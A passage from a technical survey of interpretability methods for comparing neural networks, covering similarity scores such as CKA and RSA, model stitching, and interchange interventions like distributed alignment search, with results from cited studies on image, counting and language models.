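| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.35 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 | 0.56 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
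| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity is closely related to the mutual nearest-neighbour score. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that are neighbours in either model.

The shortcut test most closely resembles the problem of the colour and shape classifiers. For an image network, CKA, Procrustes, RSA and Jaccard similarity all separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, CKA scored only 0.38, and no measure scored above 0.64. How the data is prepared can matter as much as which measure is used. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they rescale the representations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the random-label test.

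No similarity measure was best for every type of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was best for images, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The language results come from BERT, a variant called ALBERT and a model with 1.7 billion parameters, all far smaller than current leading models. The benchmark also mainly covers the last hidden layer.

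Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, asked which measures agree with behaviour across 19 image models and 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' decisions, including their mistakes. They then correlated the behavioural similarity of each pair of models with its activation similarity. The average correlations were:

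| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Some of the 19 models were untrained, and Procrustes was especially good at distinguishing these from trained ones. This is much easier than finding a subtle fault, so the correlations could be lower among models that all work well. The behaviour measured was also that of new classifiers trained on the activations, rather than that of each model's own later layers.

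Linear prediction probably did badly because it is so flexible. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, showed how flexible fitting can select the wrong model. They fitted each of 20 image models to human judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one model to generate artificial judgements and refitted all 20 to see which predicted these best. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. The fitted linear map had changed the arrangement of the inputs so much that another model could predict the judgements better.

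For language models, it makes sense to report CKA and Procrustes together, and to add a neighbour score if the concern is that a model relies on a shortcut. Agreement among these measures is only modest evidence that the models behave alike, because all of them can miss a feature that accounts for little of the variance in activations.

### Agreement on topics but not on details

The scores of current language models also depend on how fine a distinction the comparison tests. The version of RSA that Wu and Khosla used to show this, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, is a weighted correlation:

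Σ wᵢⱼ ũᵢⱼ ṽᵢⱼ / √(Σ wᵢⱼ ũᵢⱼ² · Σ wᵢⱼ ṽᵢⱼ²)

Here uᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the ranks of the distance between inputs i and j in the two models, and the tilde means the weighted average has been subtracted. In the simplest version, the weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. As the neighbourhoods grew from 0.5% to 20% of the texts, the average score rose from about 0.10 to 0.31, still well below the 0.53 for all pairs.

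The formula doesn't force this pattern. In a simulation with five groups of points, Wu and Khosla rearranged the groups but kept the distances within each group, which gave a local score of 1.00 and a global score of 0.14. Still, some of the drop in real models may come from noise that reorders close neighbours.

Wu and Khosla also tested which aspects of a sentence the agreement depends on. Their counterfactual RSA correlates model A's distances between sentences i and j with model B's distances between sentence i and an altered version of sentence j. If the alteration hardly moves a sentence's activation in model B, the score stays about the same as in ordinary RSA. A large drop means the agreement depended on what the alteration changed.

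Changes of logical scope, such as replacing "nobody" with "a person" in a sentence about someone riding a bicycle, reduced the score most, from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom ("The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president") barely changed the score. Changing clause structure or the order of two sentences also made little difference.

Two models can therefore have a fairly high RSA score even if they differ in how they represent who did what to whom. Both models may still represent the difference between the president and doctor sentences, because these contain the same words and mean pooling may have hidden much of the contrast. Some of the drop for logical scope may come from the changed words, but the drop grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the words alone don't explain it.

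This is a reason to include pairs of inputs that differ in the detail that matters when comparing models for safety. If the concern is that an assistant might send a file to the wrong person, the inputs should include requests with sender and recipient swapped. A similarity score computed on varied web text would mostly reflect whether the models distinguish broad kinds of text, such as emails and recipes.

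### What a high or low score justifies

A high score means that two models arrange the tested inputs alike in the directions with the most variance. If two models agree perfectly except on one independent feature, on which they have nothing in common, their Procrustes similarity is 1 − p, where p is that feature's share of the variance in each model. Two models can therefore score 0.95 while disagreeing completely about a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance. The hard feature in the small networks accounted for about that much and determined one of their two outputs.

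Even a perfect similarity score at one layer doesn't measure what later layers do, and they may use the same activations differently. A high score can therefore be evidence that fine-tuning left a model's main features intact, but not that fine-tuning added no harmful behaviour.

A low similarity score justifies looking further. It is stronger evidence of a real change if the models share a training recipe and harmless replicates score much higher. Before drawing conclusions, a researcher should check whether the score recovers after removing a few inputs with very large activations, and whether another measure also gives a low score. The researcher should then compare the models' outputs on the inputs whose neighbours in activation space changed most. If the outputs agree on those inputs, the difference may be harmless, or it may affect behaviour only on untested inputs.

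Causal transfer tests measure whether the later layers can use what two representations share. Their results can differ from similarity scores. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a variant of CKA could deviate significantly from the functional similarity measured by joining two networks.

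## Joining the layers of two models

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one model can work with another model's activations. The model that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model, and freeze both models so that training can't change their weights.
2. Insert a small map T that turns the sender's activation into one of the size the receiver's next layer expects.
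3. Train only T.
4. Run new inputs through the sender's early layers, then T, then the receiver's later layers.
5. Compare the accuracy of this joined model with that of the receiver alone.

The map is usually affine, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In an image network, T applies the same weights at every position, and in a transformer, to every token. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, explain that T has to be simple because a powerful map could learn the task by itself. To check for this, they joined an untrained sender to a trained receiver, and the error was high, especially at later layers. They call the joined model's extra error the stitching penalty. If the receiver makes errors on 8% of images and the joined model on 11%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

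### What the map learns to match

Let s(x) be the sender's activation for input x, r(x) the receiver's activation at the layer where the two models join, and R the receiver's later layers. The receiver alone computes R(r(x)), and the joined model computes R(T(s(x))). Researchers train T to minimise the average of one of three losses:

- Matching the correct label y: CE(R(T(s(x))), y)
- Matching the receiver's outputs: CE(R(T(s(x))), R(r(x)))
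- Matching the receiver's activations: ‖T(s(x)) − r(x)‖

CE is the cross-entropy, CE(q, p) = −Σ p_c log q_c, which is small when q assigns high probability to the labels that are likely under p. The first two losses depend on the receiver's later layers, and many papers call both task loss matching. The third, direct matching, uses neither labels nor later layers. With squared errors it is an ordinary linear regression, so it has an exact solution.

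Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared direct matching with task loss matching on replicates of image networks. Task loss matching nearly restored the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and the worst join still reached 80% of it. Direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers, possibly because regression shrinks whatever it predicts poorly. If the best prediction of a neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with its true value, the predicted values vary only half as much as the true ones, and a later neuron that responds only above a threshold may never respond. Task loss matching can correct this by scaling the prediction up. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting from the regression solution and then training on the task.

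### The argument that a successful join shows similarity

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image classifier with an error of 43%, as the receiver. When they connected another network's layers without training a map, the error exceeded 99%. With a trained map at the first layer, the error returned to 43% for all three senders they tried. At the fifth layer, it was 50% for a sender trained on the same ImageNet photos and 65% for one trained to recognise places. They concluded that early layers compute generic image features and later layers compute more specialised ones.

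Bansal and colleagues found that replicates of several image architectures could be joined at any layer with almost no penalty. They also joined networks trained on unlabelled images to a network trained with labels. In one such test the penalty was at most 3%, although CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. They took these results as evidence that good networks learn similar representations, and argued that networks with very different representations would fail the test.

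Stitching has some advantages over a similarity score. If someone adds 1,000 neurons of random noise to a representation, CKA falls, but T can discard them. The penalty is also measured in accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. Stitching can also reveal an incompatibility that CKA misses. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compared two classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. CKA between them rose from 0.76 to 0.93 with depth, but the joined model hardly improved and rejected less than half as much background as the receiver did alone.

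*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows in theory that if the receiver's later layers are the best possible and T can be any function, a join without loss means that s(x) contains all the information about the label that r(x) contains. A join can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. For example, a layer's input always joins perfectly to its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map, but the reverse join may fail if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore join the models in both directions, divide each joined model's accuracy by its receiver's, and report the lower ratio.

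Even success in both directions concerns only information about the label. Two networks that pass on a task with fine categories, such as breeds of dog, will also pass on a coarser one, such as dogs and cats, but networks that pass the coarse task may fail the fine one. The colour and shape classifiers could pass in both directions on their original images.

### Joining late layers to early ones

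Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image networks of the common ResNet design on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories. They joined all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of layers. Late sender layers worked well when joined to much earlier receiver layers, with accuracies near 90%, but early sender layers did not work when joined to late receiver layers. They had expected each layer to be compatible with only one or two layers at a similar depth.

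Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The map may only need to transfer the clear separation between categories in a late layer, or it may produce activations unlike any the receiver normally computes that still trigger the right labels. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the receiver's normal ones. The distances were usually larger than for maps trained by direct matching, but by less than they had predicted, so they left the question open.

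Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence by joining networks to themselves. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. They also checked whether each method could find the corresponding layer in a replicate. The table gives the share of layers each method identified correctly in a ResNet and in a vision transformer (ViT), a transformer for images:

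| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Replicate, ResNet | Replicate, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined accuracy, task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Joined accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Remaining distance after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would be right about 13% of the time for the ResNet and 8% for the ViT. Task loss matching often failed even to match a layer with itself, although training started from the direct-matching solution, which in that case leaves the activations unchanged. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise the receiver's normal activations. The detectors could tell mapped activations from normal ones almost perfectly in most joins made by task loss matching, which supports the second explanation.

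### Colour, noise and bird song

Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested stitching on models they knew used different information in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025). They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained the receiver to name the digit while the background varied at random, so it had to use shape. One sender learned to name the background colour while the digits varied at random. Another learned from plain patches of colour with no digits.

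They then trained the map on images in which each digit always had its own background colour. The receiver alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. Joining either colour sender to it near the input raised accuracy to 99.9%. By the usual standard, the colour models and the shape model were fully compatible.

A colour model's activations might still have carried some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images used to train and test the map. Each input was now a plain patch of colour, and the correct answer was the digit assigned to that colour. The receiver, which had learned from greyscale digits, recognised 99.0% of them. The joined model reached 100% accuracy at every layer.

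Next, they replaced the sender with random numbers. They drew one random vector for each of the ten digits, made 6,000 noisy copies of each vector, and trained the map on these. The digit receiver still assigned the right labels, and its accuracy was at least as high as its original accuracy.

Smith and colleagues repeated some of these tests with larger networks. The bird-song classifier in the table worked from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and recognised ten species. The "stylised" network learned from ImageNet photos with altered textures, so it had to rely more on shape. The joined models' accuracies, from the earliest join to the one just before the final classification layer, were:

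| Sender → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters → ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet → bird song | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

The ImageNet network joined successfully to the bird-song classifier only at the last position. There, the joined model sorted photos from ten categories into the ten bird labels better than the classifier recognised birds. The stylised network never joined successfully to the ImageNet network, so stitching doesn't make every pair look compatible.

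### Why such different models can be joined

The map only has to send each class to some activation that the receiver labels correctly. Suppose the sender's activations form one tight cluster per class, with centres m₁ to m_C, and that for each label c there is some activation t_c that the receiver labels c. An affine map can send every m_c exactly to t_c as long as no centre is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. Ten centres in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always meet this condition. This holds whether the inputs in a cluster share a shape, a colour or a random vector.

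The maps in image networks use the same weights at every position, so they are more restricted than this argument assumes, but experiments support the explanation. When Smith and colleagues widened the random clusters to make them harder to separate, accuracy in a digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. In another test, they joined a digit network to itself and trained the map to shift every label by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well in the later layers, although the network's activations for a 7 and an 8 must differ for it to tell them apart.

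An untrained sender also reached 100% on the plain colour patches, because colours can still be told apart after passing through random layers. The check with an untrained sender is therefore informative only if it uses the same inputs as the main test.

These results also undermine the idea that a sender is better than the receiver if joining them improves accuracy. Joining the colour-patch model to the digit model raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, but joining them the other way round raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%, so by that standard each would be better than the other. Joining the digit model to itself raised accuracy to 99.5%, which means the map adapts the model to the new images as well as aligning activations.

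The most striking of these experiments train the map on a task that the receiver never learned, which is not normal practice. But the first one, in which each digit always appeared on the same background colour, is an ordinary use of stitching on data that contain a shortcut. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can simply test the joined model on inputs where the cues conflict, such as a 3 on the background colour that had always gone with a 7.

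### Matching activations instead of labels

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching because it penalises activations that are far from the receiver's normal ones. They also ran versions of Ding and colleagues' tests, which check whether a measure tracks differences in the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer. Across image networks and datasets, the accuracy of directly matched models had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA.

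Direct matching still can't separate two cues that always occur together. A map from the colour classifier to the shape classifier can produce activations that are normal for the shape classifier, even though the joined model relies on colour.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg tried a compromise in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Their functional latent alignment trains the map to match the receiver's activations at the joining layer and at every later layer before the output:

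Σ_l C_l ‖R_l(T(s(x))) − r_l(x)‖ / ‖r_l(x)‖

Here r_l(x) is the receiver's normal activation at layer l, R_l(T(s(x))) is the joined model's activation there, and the weights C_l add up to 1. Dividing by the size of the normal activation keeps layers with large values from dominating the loss. Unlike direct matching, this loss penalises errors that grow in later layers. With ordinary training images, however, this loss and the others all gave high similarity in deep layers between the receiver and a sender that relied on a shortcut.

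### Using inputs that the sender can't tell apart

The same paper mainly proposes changing the inputs used to train the map. Suppose the colour classifier has discarded shape, so a red square, a red circle and a red triangle all have the same activation. The shape classifier alone gives these inputs three different labels, but the joined model must give all three the same output. If the map is trained to match the shape classifier's outputs on all of them, the best possible result is a probability of one third for each label, which is no better than guessing.

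This is the idea behind the forward-backward requirement: if the sender represents two inputs identically, the receiver should process them in a similar way whether it runs alone or in the joined model. Researchers usually don't know which inputs a sender treats as identical, so Athanasiadis and colleagues generate them:

1. For each training image x, record the sender's activation s(x).
2. Start from an image x′ of random noise, and adjust its pixels for 200 steps to bring s(x′) as close as possible to s(x).
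3. Train the map so that the joined model matches the receiver alone on x′, in its outputs, its activations or its later layers.
4. Test the joined model on ordinary images.

Training the map on the correct labels would defeat the purpose. The label is the same for x′ as for x, and the sender's activation is almost the same, so the map would learn much the same thing as before.

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three runs per comparison. For each test image, the researchers measured how closely the label probabilities of the joined model, h, agreed with those of the receiver, g:

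agreement = g · h / max(g · g, h · h)

They tried four senders: the receiver itself, a replicate, a network that learned its features without labels, and a "shortcut" network trained on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the category. The shortcut network performed only slightly above chance on ordinary photos. With ordinary training images, every loss gave high agreement in deep layers for all four senders. With the generated images, agreement for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. For the other senders, agreement fell more sharply the more their training differed from the receiver's.

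A second experiment tested whether the map could use a cue that neither model had learned. The sender had learned ten categories from ImageNet. The researchers added pixel patterns to the CIFAR-10 images used for the map, with each pattern revealing the image's category. They then moved the patterns to the wrong categories and measured how much agreement fell. The joined models relied on the cue under every loss with ordinary training, but far less, and often hardly at all, with generated images.

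The method also changed an earlier conclusion about robust networks, which are trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Robust and non-robust networks had appeared similar under ordinary stitching, but with generated images, robust networks were more similar to one another than to non-robust ones.

The results were broadly similar for other image networks, except that one large transformer couldn't be joined successfully even to itself when the map had to match outputs on generated images. It therefore makes sense to join the receiver to itself first and discard the method if that fails. All the tests used image classifiers, and nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the scores against. Applying the method to text would also require a different way to generate inputs, since a token can't be adjusted in small steps as a pixel can.

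### A control for language models

For language models, a simpler control is to transfer an activation from the wrong input. In *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a sender's activations for two candidate answers, mapped it into a receiver and added it to the receiver's activation. They compared this with a vector of equal length from another story with the same correct answer. If both vectors help equally, the transfer may only be pushing the receiver towards an answer.

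On a task about moral choices, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were 93.5% accurate with the vector from the right story, 84.9% with one from a similar story and 85.9% with no vector. In a second group of three models related to Qwen, the right story's vector had no clear advantage, although a generic vector for the correct answer strongly shifted the outputs. On a story-completion task, using the right story's vector didn't improve accuracy in either group. The researchers used the correct answer to set the direction of every vector, so these figures don't measure how well the models could cooperate unaided.

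### What failure and success show

Failure is most informative under task loss matching, because the map can use any difference between the classes. If the join still fails, the receiver probably can't use the sender's activations through such a simple map. But training may have missed a good map. When Smith and colleagues retrained the map for a join that had failed, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the starting point. Researchers should therefore try several starting points, including the regression solution.

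A partial failure can also mean the map is too simple. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined smaller and larger language models from the same family with affine maps, but didn't fully recover the larger model's performance. The models may use their activations differently, but a more flexible map might recover more of that performance.

Success under task loss matching shows that the sender's activations separate the tested classes well enough for the map and the receiver to label them, but not that the two models rely on the same features. Success under direct matching is somewhat stronger evidence of shared features because the map must also reproduce the receiver's normal activations, though a shortcut in the data can still lead to success. Success on inputs that the sender can't tell apart is the best evidence of the three that the models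 respond to the same features, at least for image classifiers.

If a fine-tuned model can be joined to its base model without losing accuracy on ordinary prompts, the base model can use the fine-tuned model's activations for those prompts. However, the fine-tuned model could also have a behaviour that only rare prompts trigger, which wouldn't affect the result. Stitching also replaces the whole activation, so it can't identify which part the receiving model uses. Exchanging only the matched parts of the two models' activations can identify this.

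## Exchanging matched parts of activations between models

A more selective test than stitching moves only part of an activation. Researchers predict how the output should change, then check whether it changes that way. The prediction can come from a second network or from a written procedure, in which case the test is against intended behaviour.

### Testing a network against a written procedure

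Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes only if both are 1. One procedure for this stores the first input as variable A and the second as variable B, then checks whether both are 1. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a network that solves the task with two neurons:

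h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

An interchange intervention can test whether the network stores A. Researchers run the network on a target input and a source input, replace part of the target's activation with the matching part of the source's, and run the rest of the network. With (0, 1) as the target and (1, 1) as the source, giving A its source value makes both variables 1, so the procedure's answer changes from no to yes. If neuron 1 stored A, swapping its value should change the network's answer in the same way. The target's activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source's is (0.60, 1.28), so the swap gives (0.60, 0.94). These values add up to 1.54, and the network's answer stays no.

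The network does store A, but in a direction that combines both neurons. Rotating the two activations clockwise by 20° turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and rotating this back gives (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates add up to 1.88, so the answer changes to yes, as predicted.

Earlier work such as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searched through candidate locations in a network for one that behaved like the variable. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation instead:

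1. Write out the procedure and choose a variable.
2. Draw many pairs of target and source inputs. For each pair, work out what the procedure would output for the target if the variable had its value from the source.
3. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates of the rotated activation should hold the variable.
4. Freeze the network and train the rotation so that the network's output after each swap matches the procedure's.
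5. Repeat the swaps on new pairs. The share of correct outputs is the interchange accuracy.

If Q is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere, the new activation is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]

For a layer with 4,096 neurons, Q has almost 17 million entries. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which applied DAS to a Llama model, learned only the k directions to swap, as the columns of a smaller matrix R. The new activation is h_target + RRᵀ(h_source − h_target). With k = 64, R has about 262,000 entries.

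This method can reveal that the colour classifier doesn't follow the intended procedure, "identify the shape, then choose its label". If the target is a red square and the source is a red circle, swapping the shape variable should change the label. No rotation can make this happen in the colour classifier, because nothing that differs between the two activations affects its answer. On the original images, the test could miss this, because every circle is blue and the search could find the coordinates for colour and swap those instead. The pairs therefore need to include inputs on which the intended procedure and the suspected shortcut give different answers.

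### What a high interchange accuracy shows

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. It had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did. They tested it against three procedures, all of which give the right answer for every input, so the network's ordinary outputs couldn't show which one it followed. For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best interchange accuracies from three runs were:

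| What the procedure stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing would give 0.50. The network's first layer therefore behaves as if it stores whether each pair matches. Swapping groups of neurons without a rotation reached at most 0.73 at that layer, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed most of this structure. The figures come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

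Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network has computed the variable. In a second experiment, a fine-tuned BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". The intended procedure decides whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. Interchange accuracy for this procedure was 100% at layer 9. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the part that seemed to hold the relation between the words, and could swap the first word's identity separately with 97% to 98% accuracy. That part of the activation therefore contained the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. The same check on the object-matching network gave 51%, so its first layer seemed to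 store the relation itself.

Interchange accuracy needs baselines, just as similarity scores do. One is the chance level, which is 50% for a yes-or-no answer but much lower when the network must produce a whole sequence. Another is the accuracy reached on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy above chance in small untrained networks, but could in untrained networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A wide layer contains so many random directions that some happen to change the output in the desired way. The untrained baseline is therefore especially important for large language models, which have wide layers.

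The network's accuracy without any intervention is a practical upper limit on this score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used that limit in an experiment that replaced the whole activation at the token where a language model makes its prediction. In the first three layers, the output never followed the source. At the best layer, in models with more than 160 million parameters, the output followed the source in 92% to 98% of cases, about as often as the models were right without intervention. But replacing a whole activation in a late layer will usually transfer the answer, because little computation remains. A high score from such a replacement is therefore much less informative than a high score from replacing a few coordinates in an early layer.

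DAS can also become meaningless if the map is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it. One assumption is that every input produces a different activation. A flexible enough map can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute the predicted answer itself, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer.

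Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. A nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained version of the object-matching network. The researchers also used a language task with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models, which produce nonsense. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, orthogonal maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete.

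Restricting the map to rotations therefore makes the test much more informative, but researchers may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. A low score shows only that they found no rotation for that procedure at that layer, so the network may still use the variable. Sutter and colleagues point out that several algorithms can fit the same network, so a high score doesn't rule out other procedures. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect match requires perfect interchange accuracy for every variable in the procedure.

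### Three ways to count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested networks against procedures much like "count the items, then print one mark for each". Each sequence contained 1 to 20 items, then a signal, and the network had to print the same number of marks and stop. They compared the networks with three programs:

- Up-down: one count goes up with each item and down with each mark, and the program stops at zero.
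- Up-up: one count tracks items and another tracks marks, and the program stops when they are equal.
- Recount: the program keeps no running count. At each step it goes back over the whole sequence, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each mark.

Because the programs always produce the same output, researchers have to change a variable partway through to tell them apart. For example, if they change the up-down count from 3 to 5 while the program is printing, it will print five more marks instead of three.

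The researchers tested transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps all the information it retains from earlier tokens in a single hidden state. When the items and marks were different tokens, the recurrent networks fitted the up-down program better than the up-up program.

In an LSTM with a 20-neuron hidden state, two neurons correlated closely with the count, but correlation alone would have been misleading. Swapping both neurons gave an interchange accuracy of only 40%, with no clear pattern in the errors. With a learned linear map, swapping a single direction in an LSTM of the same size gave 83%.

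When items and marks were the same token, GRUs fitted neither program well under a rotation. Allowing any invertible linear map raised interchange accuracy above 95% for both programs. The up-down count is the number of items minus the number of marks, so a linear map can construct it from the two counts of the up-up program. With this map, the researchers could control the network's behaviour precisely, but they couldn't tell which program the network was using. The map fitted a third program less well, with interchange accuracy of 72% for GRUs trained with different tokens and 89% for those trained with the same token.

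Small transformers used the recount program. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's whole first-layer activation at the latest token with one from another sequence, its behaviour didn't change. To update a running count, each token would need the previous token's count, which becomes available only one layer later. A two-layer transformer therefore can't pass a running count along 20 tokens, but it can add up the whole sequence again at each step. Some transformers with information about token positions also relied partly on position, until the researchers added filler tokens that made position an unreliable guide to the count.

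### Model Alignment Search

Grant's Model Alignment Search (MAS) extends the swap to two networks. It learns one rotation per model, multiplied by a scale factor, so that the same coordinates hold the shared information in both models. To move that information from model j to model i, the new activation is

h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ)Qᵢ h_target + Dⱼ Qⱼ h_source]

Here h_target comes from model i and h_source from model j. The matrices Dᵢ and Dⱼ select the shared coordinates, with extra rows or columns of zeros if the models have different widths. If i and j are the same model, the formula reduces to the one for DAS.

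Suppose model 1 has the activation (3, 1). Its count is already in the first coordinate, so its rotation can leave the activation unchanged. Model 2 has the activation (−4, 5), and its rotation turns this into (5, 4), which puts its count of 5 in the first coordinate. Replacing model 1's first coordinate with this 5 gives (5, 1). If the two models share a code for the count, model 1 should now act as if its count were 5. If it is partway through printing marks, it should print five more and stop.

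The swap must also work in the other direction. Putting model 1's count into model 2's rotated activation gives (3, 4). Reversing model 2's rotation turns this into (−4, 3), and model 2 should now print three more marks. In both directions, the second coordinate of the rotated activation stays the same, which preserves whatever else the receiving model was representing.

Training minimises the average loss over all directions of transfer:

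L = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

N is the number of models, and L(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) measures how far model i's output is from the predicted output after model i receives information from model j. With two models, there are four directions of exchange: 1 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 2 to 2. The swaps within a model push the search towards coordinates that affect that model's own behaviour.

The predicted output depends on what the researcher wants to compare. To compare a single variable, such as the count, the researcher takes the prediction from a written procedure. To compare everything that affects behaviour, the researcher predicts that the target model will continue as the source model would have. The second prediction needs no written procedure, so it also suits tasks that nobody knows how to describe step by step.

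Grant reports the interchange accuracy of the worst direction. If the four accuracies were 99%, 98%, 96% and 55%, Grant would report 55%, because the average of 87% would hide that one model can't use the other's information. Grant measures each accuracy on swaps held out from training, and a trial in the counting tasks is correct only if every predictable token is right.

### Results on small networks

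Between GRU replicates trained on the counting task, MAS transferred behaviour at both the input embeddings (the activations for individual tokens before further processing) and the hidden states. RSA gave a low score for the embeddings of the same networks, partly because it used Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation on the same distances gave a score close to the maximum. The difference RSA suggested didn't affect what the networks could exchange.

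Grant found the opposite when comparing GRUs with two-layer transformers. CKA and RSA both suggested that the hidden states were fairly similar, but interchange accuracy was low. The earlier experiments showed the reason. A GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, while a transformer recounts the sequence at each step, so changing the activation at one token has little effect on what the transformer does next. Both networks had almost perfect accuracy but used different procedures, which the similarity scores barely reflected. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) also describes a mismatch between similarity and usability in language models.

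The low accuracy also depends on swapping one token at a time. Grant's stepwise version swaps activations at every token from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point, which can transfer information even if a model recounts. A transfer between two architectures may therefore fail only because the researcher swapped activations at too few tokens.

Other experiments compared GRUs trained on different counting tasks. One group printed as many marks as there were items. Another printed the remainder after dividing the number of items by four, and a third rounded the number of items to the nearest multiple of three. DAS could find a single count variable in each group. But interchange accuracy was lower when MAS moved the count between groups than when DAS moved it within a group, so the groups didn't encode the count in fully interchangeable ways.

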